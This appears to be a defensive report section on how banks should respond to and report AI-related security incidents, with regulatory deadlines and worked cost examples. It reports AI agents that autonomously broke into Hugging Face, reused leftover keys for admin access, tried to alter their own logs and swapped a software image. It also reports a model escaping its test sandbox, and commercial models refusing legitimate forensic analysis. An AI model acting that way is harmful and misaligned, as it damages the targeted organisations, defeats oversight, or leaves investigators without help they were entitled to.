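### Preserving evidence

DZone's *AI incident response runbook* advises staff to save the model, its instructions and its settings before any rollback to an earlier version. Engineers under pressure often want to roll back at once, which can erase the only copy of the version that failed.

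Investigators of an ordinary intrusion save disks and network logs. For an AI system, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends also keeping prompts, answers, calls to tools, searches of document stores and the identity of the user or system behind each. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* also recommends keeping a record of changes to the model's memory. Investigators need the original answers because a language model may respond differently to the same prompt the next time. If an AI provider hosts the model, the bank cannot copy it and should ask the provider in writing to keep the version involved in the incident and its logs.

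Storage is rarely an obstacle to keeping conversation logs, since 20,000 conversations a day at 50 kilobytes each take up one gigabyte. Privacy is more difficult because customers type account numbers and details of their debts into the chat window. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping these logs and protecting them as sensitive archives.

Agents can also damage evidence or make it harder to interpret. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs, so logs belong on a system that agents cannot change. According to SANS, investigators at Hugging Face had to sort through the agents' commentary and scattered test code that looked just like malicious software.

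Hugging Face reconstructed much of the intrusion from logs it recovered from an outside machine while stopping the attack. A bank should not count on recovering such logs, because it would normally need help from the machine's owner or the police.

*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests keeping observations apart from explanations. For example, "the agent unblocked 14 cards" is an observation, while "an intruder told it to" is an explanation. If staff record that explanation as fact on the first evening, they may stop looking for a software fault.

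### When commercial models refuse to help

Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack because people could not have read more than 17,000 events quickly enough. It first sent the material to leading commercial models. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the requests contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

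The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. According to SANS, AI-assisted analysis helped the company rebuild timelines in about a day, when this would once have taken three or four. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face does not see this as an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advises firms to have a suitable model ready before an incident. A bank can test one on logs from a past incident. It should also determine in advance whether its supervisors would accept a Chinese model.

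A bank may already own servers that run an open-weight model as a fallback for customer chat. If its AI provider is breached, it will need to run the fallback and investigate the breach at the same time, so it should check that the servers can handle both.

A bank could also apply for vetted access to a commercial model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access after the incident. This may produce better analysis, but it is no use if that provider is under investigation.

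Whichever model the bank uses, investigators should check a sample of its findings against the original logs. Attack data may contain text that acts as an instruction to the model reading it, so the model should have no access to other systems.

### Revoking credentials and recognising a shared incident

After an ordinary break-in, staff reset passwords and cancel keys that the intruder may have seen. With AI systems, they also have to look for keys in prompts, logs, agents' memory and messages between agents. According to noze, a simple search of the logs at Hugging Face found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the agents' messages. Cancelling every key that a compromised machine could reach is therefore safer than cancelling only those that appear in the log.

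Responders should first revoke any keys that can be used to create other credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Cancelling individual logins would not have prevented this, because the agents could issue themselves new ones.

OpenAI and Hugging Face also learned through the credentials that they were investigating the same event. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. When they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, they learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

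This match came four days after Hugging Face's announcement. It depended on OpenAI saving the files before removing them, and on Hugging Face knowing which credentials it had replaced. A bank and its AI provider could make the same comparison within hours of a breach. If the keys are long and random, the two can exchange hashes so that neither has to reveal a working key.

### Rebuilding, checking and returning to service

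According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because investigators could not reliably tell harmless test code from hidden malicious software. Rebuilding costs more than cleaning individual machines, but it does not depend on investigators finding all the malicious software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists replaceable infrastructure among the measures that worked.

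Rebuilding the machines does not repair a faulty model. If an attacker altered the weights, the bank needs to restore a copy from before the change. If the model's own behaviour caused the incident, as at OpenAI, an older copy may behave the same way, so the bank has to replace the model or give it fewer permissions.

The bank's routine integrity checks apply here, but staff have to choose the right date for the trusted copy. In the Friday exercise, a copy from Thursday might contain the same altered weights, even though the first warning came on Friday evening.

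Staff also have to check whatever the intruder could have changed, even without signs of a change. The agents at Hugging Face had gained permission to alter source code, so the company reviewed the code, found no unauthorised edits and confirmed that its published packages matched their expected hashes. OpenAI found that agents had replaced a trusted software image in an internal store, but found no evidence that any machine had run the replacement.

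Service can then return in stages. OpenAI (2026) reports that it approves each type of work separately, with restricted network access and extra monitoring, and has accepted slower research as a result. A bank might let its chat model answer general questions first, then read customers' accounts, and finally make changes to their cards, with a person confirming each change. Someone other than the manager whose targets depend on the service should approve each stage.

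### A new kind of attacker or poor governance

OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" in July and a "warning shot" in August. It believes the agents showed that AI can now combine flaws, share discoveries and carry out a long attack without human direction. It also expects outside attackers to have similar tools soon. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, expects the incident to be seen as a turning point in AI safety, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

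Recorded Future considers the Hugging Face breach mainly a governance failure. It argues that most of the methods were familiar from human attacks, and that OpenAI should have made up for the missing safeguards with stricter isolation and automatic shutdown. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not improve its monitoring after learning that agents were exploiting the server.

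Good evidence supports both readings, but they explain different parts of the incident. The agents went from one compromised machine at Hugging Face to administrator control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Most of their attempts failed, but they could try so many that a few successes were enough. Their abilities explain that speed, but not why OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June or resumed testing on 7 July, since staff made both decisions before the attack on Hugging Face began.

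Commercial interests may bias both accounts. A story about unprecedented abilities makes OpenAI's models look powerful and its mistakes seem harder to foresee, while Recorded Future and IANS sell security advice. A bank planning its response can learn more from the governance failures, because it can correct the same faults in its own organisation. The agents' abilities mainly affect how fast the bank has to act. On 11 July, the agents averaged about 320 actions an hour, so they could have taken about 160 more during a half-hour meeting.

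### If a bank's AI provider is breached

Suppose the bank's AI provider warns that an intruder may have reached the servers running the provider's model. The bank uses the model for customer chat and for the agent that changes cards. A vendor also uses it to explain fraud scores, but a separate model produces the scores.

| Period | Switch off | Keep running | Work to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The agent's card permissions within 15 minutes, then the connection to the provider | Card payments, fraud scoring, phone lines | Save logs and settings, start the chat fallback, call in phone staff |
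| First day | Every key that the provider or the bank's gateway held, and the vendor's written explanations | Chat on the fallback, without the agent | Review the agent's card changes, compare stolen credentials with the provider, make any legally required reports |
| First week | Old accounts and any machine that staff cannot show to be clean | Services that have passed their checks | Rebuild the gateway, test the provider's restored model, reconnect in stages |

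The bank can keep the connection open if the provider shows that the intrusion was limited to, for example, its billing system. A general assurance is not enough. Before cancelling keys, staff should check that the fallback has its own account.

Stopping an AI system too early or too late costs money, and the balance differs between services. Suppose that stopping the card agent sends 30 requests an hour to staff at £6 each, or £180 an hour. If an intruder controls the agent, it unblocks four stolen cards an hour, the rate in the Friday exercise, and each costs the bank £400, or £1,600 an hour in total. Stopping the agent is then cheaper on average if the chance of a compromise is above 180/1,600, or about 11%.

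The fraud model needs stronger evidence. With the bank's earlier figures, attempted fraud is £160,000 a day, of which the model misses £32,000 and the fixed rules miss £80,000. If an attacker had made the model approve every fraud, the whole £160,000 would get through. Writing q for the chance of this, and assuming that the model otherwise works normally, switching to the rules saves money if

32,000 + 128,000 × q > 80,000

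so q has to be above 37.5%. The threshold is higher if the bank also counts the genuine customers whose payments the rules refuse, and lower if criminals who have tampered with the model attempt extra fraud to exploit it.

The narrow backdoor that approved payments to a ticket seller cost £8,000 a day, while replacing the model with rules would cost an extra £48,000, so the bank should keep the model and put a limit on payments to that seller. If the bank does not know how far the tampering goes, it can require every payment to pass both the model and the rules. Missed fraud then cannot exceed £80,000 a day at the usual level of attempts, whatever the attacker has done to the model, but the bank may refuse up to 6% of genuine payments instead of 2%.

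The plan should include these thresholds, because staff will not have time to work them out during an incident. Managers also have to accept false alarms. If staff stop the card agent whenever the chance of a compromise reaches 11%, most stops at that threshold will prove unnecessary. If managers criticise an employee for one of them, that employee may wait too long the next time.

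## Reporting incidents and coordinating firms, AI providers and authorities

While some staff decide whether to stop an AI system, others have to work out which authorities to notify and how soon. A false alarm usually needs no report, but a serious incident may need several because each country where the bank operates has its own rules, and AI providers have separate reporting duties under AI laws.

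### Who has to report, and when

The table shows the main duties as of early December 2026. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms to their national supervisor | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours for the first notice, 72 more for an update, then a month for the final report |
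| 36-hour rule (US) | Banks to their main federal regulator | Determining that a serious incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| 36-hour rule (US) | Some suppliers to the banks they serve | Determining that an incident has disrupted a service, or probably will, for at least 4 hours | As soon as possible |
| Critical-infrastructure reporting law (US, not yet in force) | Firms in 16 sectors to CISA | Reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred, or paying a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom |
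| General duty of openness (UK, until March 2027) | Regulated firms to their regulators | An event the regulators would expect to know about | No fixed number of hours |
| Incident-reporting rules (UK, from 18 March 2027) | Regulated firms to their regulators | Determining that the incident meets a regulator's threshold | 24 hours, with final details 30 working days after the incident ends |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models to the AI Office | Becoming aware of a serious incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
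| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most capable models to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of such models to the state's Department of Financial Services | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |

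The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets DORA's reporting deadlines. An incident normally counts as major if it affects a critical service and crosses two of several thresholds, such as two hours of downtime, effects in two EU countries or losses above €100,000. A break-in that could lead to lost data is enough without a second threshold. The first notice is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major and no later than 24 hours after the bank became aware of it. If the bank recognises only later that the incident is major, it has four hours from then. When a deadline falls on a weekend, many smaller firms can wait until noon on the next working day, but banks can do this only for the final report.

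The US rule gives banks more time and does not count the time they spend assessing how serious an incident is. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) explains that the agencies want to hear early enough to react before a threat spreads through the financial system. Banks can give notice by phone or email. They must do so when an incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, services to a material part of their customers, a major source of their income, or operations that matter to the country's financial stability.

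Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, firms will also have to report incidents to CISA once the agency's detailed rule takes effect. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. CISA estimates that the rule as proposed would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

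Under the UK's new rules, as under the American one, the reporting deadline runs from when the firm itself judges that an incident is reportable. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026) sets no numerical thresholds. A firm must report an incident that puts its own soundness, UK financial stability or, for insurers, policyholders at risk, but not near misses. Payment providers must report within four hours of detection, according to TLT's *FCA and PRA publish final rules on operational incident reporting*.

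The laws on AI providers were written mainly to deal with disasters. Under the EU's code of practice, a provider has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers that have not signed the code must still report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the AI Act's rules up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

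New York's deadline for reporting incidents is a fifth as long as California's (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), but which incidents must be reported matters more to a bank than the deadline. In California, a break-in that reaches a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A break-in that only stopped a bank from lending would not qualify on that ground. New York's law is also aimed at catastrophic harm.

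### One breach in three cities

Suppose a Frankfurt bank has a branch in London and a federally licensed branch in New York. Companies use its online service to draw on their credit lines, and an AI provider's model reads each request and prepares the paperwork. At 22:00 London time on Thursday 14 January 2027, the provider confirms that an intruder has altered the model. At 09:00 on Friday, the provider withdraws the model and emails its customers, and the bank's service stops in all three cities.

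By noon, the service has been down for three hours and companies in Germany and France cannot borrow, so the bank classifies the incident as major under DORA. At 14:00, it determines that the incident also meets the American test. All times are London time.

| Latest time | Who must hear | From whom | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 16:00 | The German supervisor BaFin, which informs the ECB if the bank is under its direct supervision | Bank | DORA, four hours after classification |
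| Friday, in practice | UK regulators | Bank | The general duty of openness |
| Sunday 02:00 | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Bank | The 36-hour rule |
| Sunday 22:00 | New York's Department of Financial Services | Provider | RAISE Act, but only if this is a critical safety incident |
| Monday 09:00 | Data-protection authorities | Bank | EU and UK law, if the breach puts people's data at risk |
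| Monday 16:00 | BaFin | Bank | DORA update, if the first notice went in at the deadline |
| Tuesday 22:00 | The AI Office | Provider | The EU code, if the provider has signed it and this is a serious breach |
| 29 January | California's Office of Emergency Services | Provider | SB 53, but only if this is a critical safety incident |
| 18 February | BaFin | Bank | DORA final report, or later if the bank has sent further updates |

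If the UK's new rules already applied and the bank judged at 13:00 on Friday that the incident met the threshold, it would have until 13:00 on Saturday to report it. If CISA's rule applied as proposed, the bank would have to report to CISA by 14:00 on Monday. A New York branch with a state licence would report to the Federal Reserve instead of the Comptroller, and would also have 72 hours to tell the state's Department of Financial Services.

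The first three notices describe the same outage to different authorities. The bank can save some work by agreeing on one set of facts and sending all three on Friday afternoon, even though the American deadline is a day and a half later. This also prevents one authority from hearing about the incident from another. The UK already lets firms send a single report to both the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA.

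In the US, a bank may be exempt from reporting to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable, and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. But CISA's proposed rule named no existing report that would qualify (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The notice that banks give their regulators may not be similar enough, because it can be a short phone call. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, says that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final rule to existing ones (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Until CISA publishes that rule, a bank should plan to report to both CISA and its banking regulator.

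### When the provider has to warn the bank

In this example, the provider knew about the intruder eleven hours before the bank did. If the Frankfurt office opened at 07:00 London time and the model handled 40 requests an hour, the model would have handled 80 requests after the provider knew that someone had altered it.

Several laws almost require an earlier warning. *Computer-Security Incident Notification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits the American supplier duty to services under the Bank Service Company Act. The Act covers clerical and bookkeeping work for banks, so a model that prepares loan documents might qualify, but the provider may disagree. The incident must also disrupt or degrade the service for at least four hours. A provider might not consider a model degraded if it answers on time and only a few of its answers are wrong.

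EU and UK data-protection law requires a supplier that handles personal data for a bank to tell the bank about a breach of that data without undue delay. This duty does not apply if the intruder changed the model but touched no personal data. In the UK, critical third parties must report serious incidents to the affected firms as well as the regulators, but the Treasury has not designated any company whose main business is selling AI models. DORA leaves much of this to contracts and specifies terms that firms should agree with their technology suppliers (Linklaters, 2026). Under the AI laws in the table, reports go to governments, which may not pass them on to customers in time.

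The gap is widest when the bank buys the model through a software vendor, because the provider may not know that the bank uses the model. If an intruder alters the model's weights without interrupting the service or leaking personal data, none of these laws clearly requires the provider to warn the bank. The vendor's contract with the provider therefore has to require a warning, and the bank's contract with the vendor has to require the vendor to pass it on.

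### A common format for reports

The Financial Stability Board's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), published in April 2025, is a partial remedy. It is a standard set of definitions and questions about an operational incident, such as when it began, which services it affected and what caused it. A firm adds information as it learns more. Because the answers have a fixed structure, computers at different authorities can read and compare them.

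A common format for incident reports would save staff from answering the same question several times. If four authorities each ask 50 questions about an incident, and 35 of the questions are the same in substance, staff could write 95 answers instead of 200, because they would write the 35 shared answers once and 15 more for each authority. The larger benefit may be that if twenty banks name the same AI provider and model version in the same field, a supervisor can find the common cause with a simple search. This would work only if the form had a field for the model version, which the EU's register of suppliers does not.

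The UK regulators revised their form to match the final version of FIRE, and say their approach also fits DORA. The EU had settled DORA's reporting rules before the Financial Stability Board finished FIRE. Authorities can decide how much of FIRE to adopt, and adopting it does not require them to agree on deadlines or on which incidents firms must report. Adrian and colleagues want more consistent thresholds across countries as well as consistent terms. Consistent thresholds would help a bank that reports in several countries more than a common form alone, but they are harder to achieve because countries' thresholds reflect different laws. Some UK firms asked for fixed thresholds like DORA's, while others wanted to rely entirely on their own judgement.

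### Who passes warnings on

Incident reporting mostly passes information from firms to supervisors. Other banks also need to know quickly which server an attacker is using or which software to patch, and several bodies try to help share this information.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC, a non-profit owned by financial firms | Send technical warnings to members in many countries, without naming the victim if it prefers | Members choose what to share |
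| Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), UK | Bring banks and authorities together to write guidance and prepare sector-wide exercises | Its guidance is voluntary |
| CISA's AI playbook, January 2025 | Show AI companies and their users what to report about an incident, and how CISA would pass it on | Reporting is voluntary |
| Proposed AI information-sharing centre, US | Connect AI companies with operators of critical infrastructure | Still a proposal, in a 2025 government plan that set no opening date |
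| EU systemic cyber incident coordination framework | Link financial authorities when an incident threatens several countries | Banks are not members |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Agree principles among finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, and rehearse cross-border incidents | It cannot make binding rules |

FS-ISAC is probably the most useful to a bank in the first hours of an attack, because its members can act on a warning immediately. In the South Korean bank hack, one bank could have used it to circulate the attacker's internet addresses while others were still unaffected. Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* points out that smaller banks depend heavily on what larger ones share. But FS-ISAC serves the financial sector, and the first signs of trouble with a model may appear at an AI company or at one of its customers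 in another industry.

CISA's playbook and the proposed AI-ISAC are meant to cover that part of the problem. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed AI-ISAC and asked the Department of Homeland Security to lead it. A bank should not include the centre in a response plan until the centre has staff and a contact number. Once working, such a centre might have matched the stolen credentials across the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations in less than the four days the companies took after Hugging Face's announcement.

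The EU framework and the G7 group are less involved in the technical work, and neither can order an AI provider to restore a model. The European Supervisory Authorities began setting up the EU framework in 2024 so that authorities would have contacts and procedures before a crisis. If banks in several countries lost access to the same AI provider, supervisors could use the framework to compare how far the disruption had spread and avoid giving contradictory instructions. In 2024, the G7 group held an exercise on a large cross-border cyberattack.

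In November 2026, CISA also improved its existing voluntary reporting form. The form now uses MITRE's ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of techniques, to ask about attackers' methods, so that analysts can connect incidents that look unrelated.

### Why firms hold back

A bank that shares details of an attack helps other banks, but bears most of the risk of sharing them. Customers' lawyers might use an early guess about the cause as evidence of negligence. Depositors might hear of the incident before the bank can say whether their money is safe. An AI provider has similar worries, and may also fear that describing how the intruder got in will help other attackers.

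Firms also worry about how well authorities protect the information they collect. At CISA's public meetings in June 2026, some participants warned that incident reports would gather details of firms' systems and unrepaired flaws in one place, according to Fein and colleagues. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency disclosed that intruders had read officials' emails, including sensitive information about banks. In July 2026, the three US banking agencies agreed to review the most sensitive documents at the bank instead of copying them to their own systems. They also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering a breach of its confidential supervisory information, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026).

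The law gives some protection to firms that report incidents or share threat information. Reports under the US critical-infrastructure law will be exempt from freedom-of-information requests and will not waive the firm's legal privilege, and regulators will not be able to base enforcement on their contents. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields firms from lawsuits over sharing technical threat data. It lapsed for several weeks in 2025, and Congress then renewed it only for short periods, so lawyers should check that it is in force before the bank relies on it. In the EU, DORA allows financial firms to exchange threat information in trusted groups and to report serious threats voluntarily, even if no incident has followed. The Commission says that an AI provider does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting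 under the EU AI Act*.

These protections mostly cover the report, not the failure it describes. A regulator can still act on a weak password it finds during its own inspection, and a customer can still sue over a loss. The firm's reputation has no statutory protection either. The Prudential Regulation Authority plans to publish incident findings only in anonymised, combined form, but readers may easily recognise a large bank whose service was down on the day of an incident.

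### The leak about PHP

Even when everyone is willing to share, telling more people about a flaw increases the risk that an attacker finds out. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models.

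Word of the flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready. Many people feared that attackers could use AI to find the flaws from a hint and exploit them before websites had installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

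A simple calculation shows why wide advance warnings are hard to keep secret. If each of n recipients independently has a probability e of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.5%, which is only a guess:

| Organisations told in advance | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Keeping the group small also leaves everyone outside it unprepared when the fix comes out. Attackers can then compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and AI makes this faster. A bank that learns about the flaw at the same time as the attackers may need hours just to find out where it uses PHP.

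The best compromise is probably to share different details with different groups. Developers and a few large hosting companies need the technical description early so that they can write and test the fix. Banks could receive a notice that a critical PHP update will arrive at a certain hour, with no description of the flaw. They could then call in staff and decide which websites they can switch off. An attacker who read even that notice could set AI agents to search PHP's code for the flaw, so the notice should go out hours before the fix, not weeks. FS-ISAC and many security teams already label messages by colour to show how far recipients may pass them on, which works as long as recipients follow the labels.

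The mild outcome does not prove that the leak was harmless, because websites may have escaped only through their owners' strong reaction, or because the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared. The emergency measures also kept readers from using some sites normally. A bank that shut its customer website for the same reason would be accepting a certain interruption to avoid a possible break-in, and should compare the expected length of the closure with its impact tolerance.

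### Access to the strongest defensive AI

AI models that can find software flaws raise the same problem of whom to tell first. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because of its hacking abilities. In Anthropic's tests, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the security-focused system OpenBSD for 27 years. The company had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and attributed these abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. In one controlled test, Mythos escaped its isolated environment and published details of an exploit without being told to.

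Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model through Project Glasswing so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. The programme started with 12 partners, $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations for open-source security, according to Adrian and colleagues. OpenAI soon announced a similar programme, Daybreak, for its GPT-5.5 model (Linklaters, 2026).

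Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear evidence that it was better at finding them in practice. Finding flaws matters more to defenders, but early access also gave banks a chance to see which of their known weaknesses were most urgent.

European banks and regulators complained in 2026 that they had only limited access to Mythos, and some worried that US banks would be the first to test future models too, Khaleej Times reports. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among Glasswing's founding partners. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has since urged company leaders to join a US-focused industry group on AI risks. In its July warning, the ESRB also listed the concentration of leading AI providers overseas among its main concerns.

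Starting with a small group made sense because Anthropic could watch a few partners closely, and a flaw that one of them finds in a common operating system gets repaired for everyone who installs the update. European banks therefore benefited from Glasswing without being members. But these repairs do not cover software that a bank has written itself or the way it has connected its systems, which only someone with access to both the model and the bank's code can check. Adrian and colleagues describe a related problem in poorer countries, where banks often use specialised software from small vendors who are slow to repair it.

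Delays in access also do more harm as the models improve. Linklaters reports that AISI has found AI's cyber ability may be doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in six months. By that measure, a bank that always got access six months late would defend itself with a tool less than half as capable as the newest one.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The release narrowed the gap for ordinary work, but such safeguards can also block security teams, as Hugging Face found in July. The European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, planned to publish a blueprint by the end of 2026 on how AI providers can give European organisations access to their models for cyber defence. The blueprint would be guidance and would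 not oblige a provider to give any particular bank access.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

Governments and companies have proposed several remedies, each for a different part of the problem.

| Proposal | What it would improve | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty on AI providers to warn financial customers | The hours when only the provider knows | Too many warnings, and a greater risk of leaks |
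| Joint exercises with AI providers | Contacts and decisions across companies | Providers cannot join an exercise for every customer |
| Shared alerts under the Paris Call | Warnings across borders and industries | No deadline, and important companies and countries are missing |
| Agreed rules on access to defensive models | Late access for banks outside the US | A larger group is harder to supervise |

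A direct duty would help the bank in the three-city example most. The usual objection is that providers would warn customers about everything. If a provider had 2,000 financial customers and investigated 50 suspicious events a year, only one of which was a real break-in, warning every customer each time would produce 100,000 messages. Because 98% of them would be false alarms, banks would soon stop reading them.

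The American agencies dealt with a similar objection when they wrote the 36-hour rule. Their first draft would have required suppliers to alert two people at each bank immediately after any incident the suppliers believed could disrupt a service for four hours. After industry comments, the final rule required a warning to one contact, and only once the supplier had determined that a material disruption had happened or was reasonably likely. A duty on AI providers could likewise begin when a provider confirms that someone has gained unauthorised access to a system serving the customer. It should cover altered models and stolen data even if the service never stops. This would modestly extend an existing rule, and the early warning seems worth the added burden.

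Leaks are harder to avoid, since a warning to 2,000 banks will probably become public within hours. But the first message could leave out how the intruder got in and give only the affected service, the time from which customers should distrust its answers, and anything they should disconnect.

Joint exercises would show whether anyone acts on such a message. The Friday exercise for the loss of an AI provider left the provider out, so it could not test whether the provider's security staff and the bank's could reach and understand each other. Adrian and colleagues also want exercises to include the financial consequences of an outage, such as banks running short of cash because payments have stopped. An AI provider with customers in every industry cannot run exercises with each of them separately, and may not want to reveal its weaknesses in front of its customers. One exercise a year for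 the whole sector, perhaps through CMORG in the UK, would be more realistic.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the newest proposal. Under it, on 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They also promised outside testing of models "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

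Google's absence from the signatories matters to banks because it supplies both models and cloud services. But a voluntary promise can take effect sooner than a law, and two of the signatories were involved in the incidents that showed the need for it. The first serious incident at a signatory will be a fair test of the promise if outsiders can find out when the company knew about the incident and when it sent the alert.

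In the meantime, a bank can add the missing duty to its contracts. It can ask the provider for a first warning within four hours of confirmed unauthorised access, and give the provider a contact who answers at weekends. The contract should also let the bank pass the warning to its supervisors and FS-ISAC, because an ordinary confidentiality clause might otherwise prevent it from alerting other banks that use the same model.
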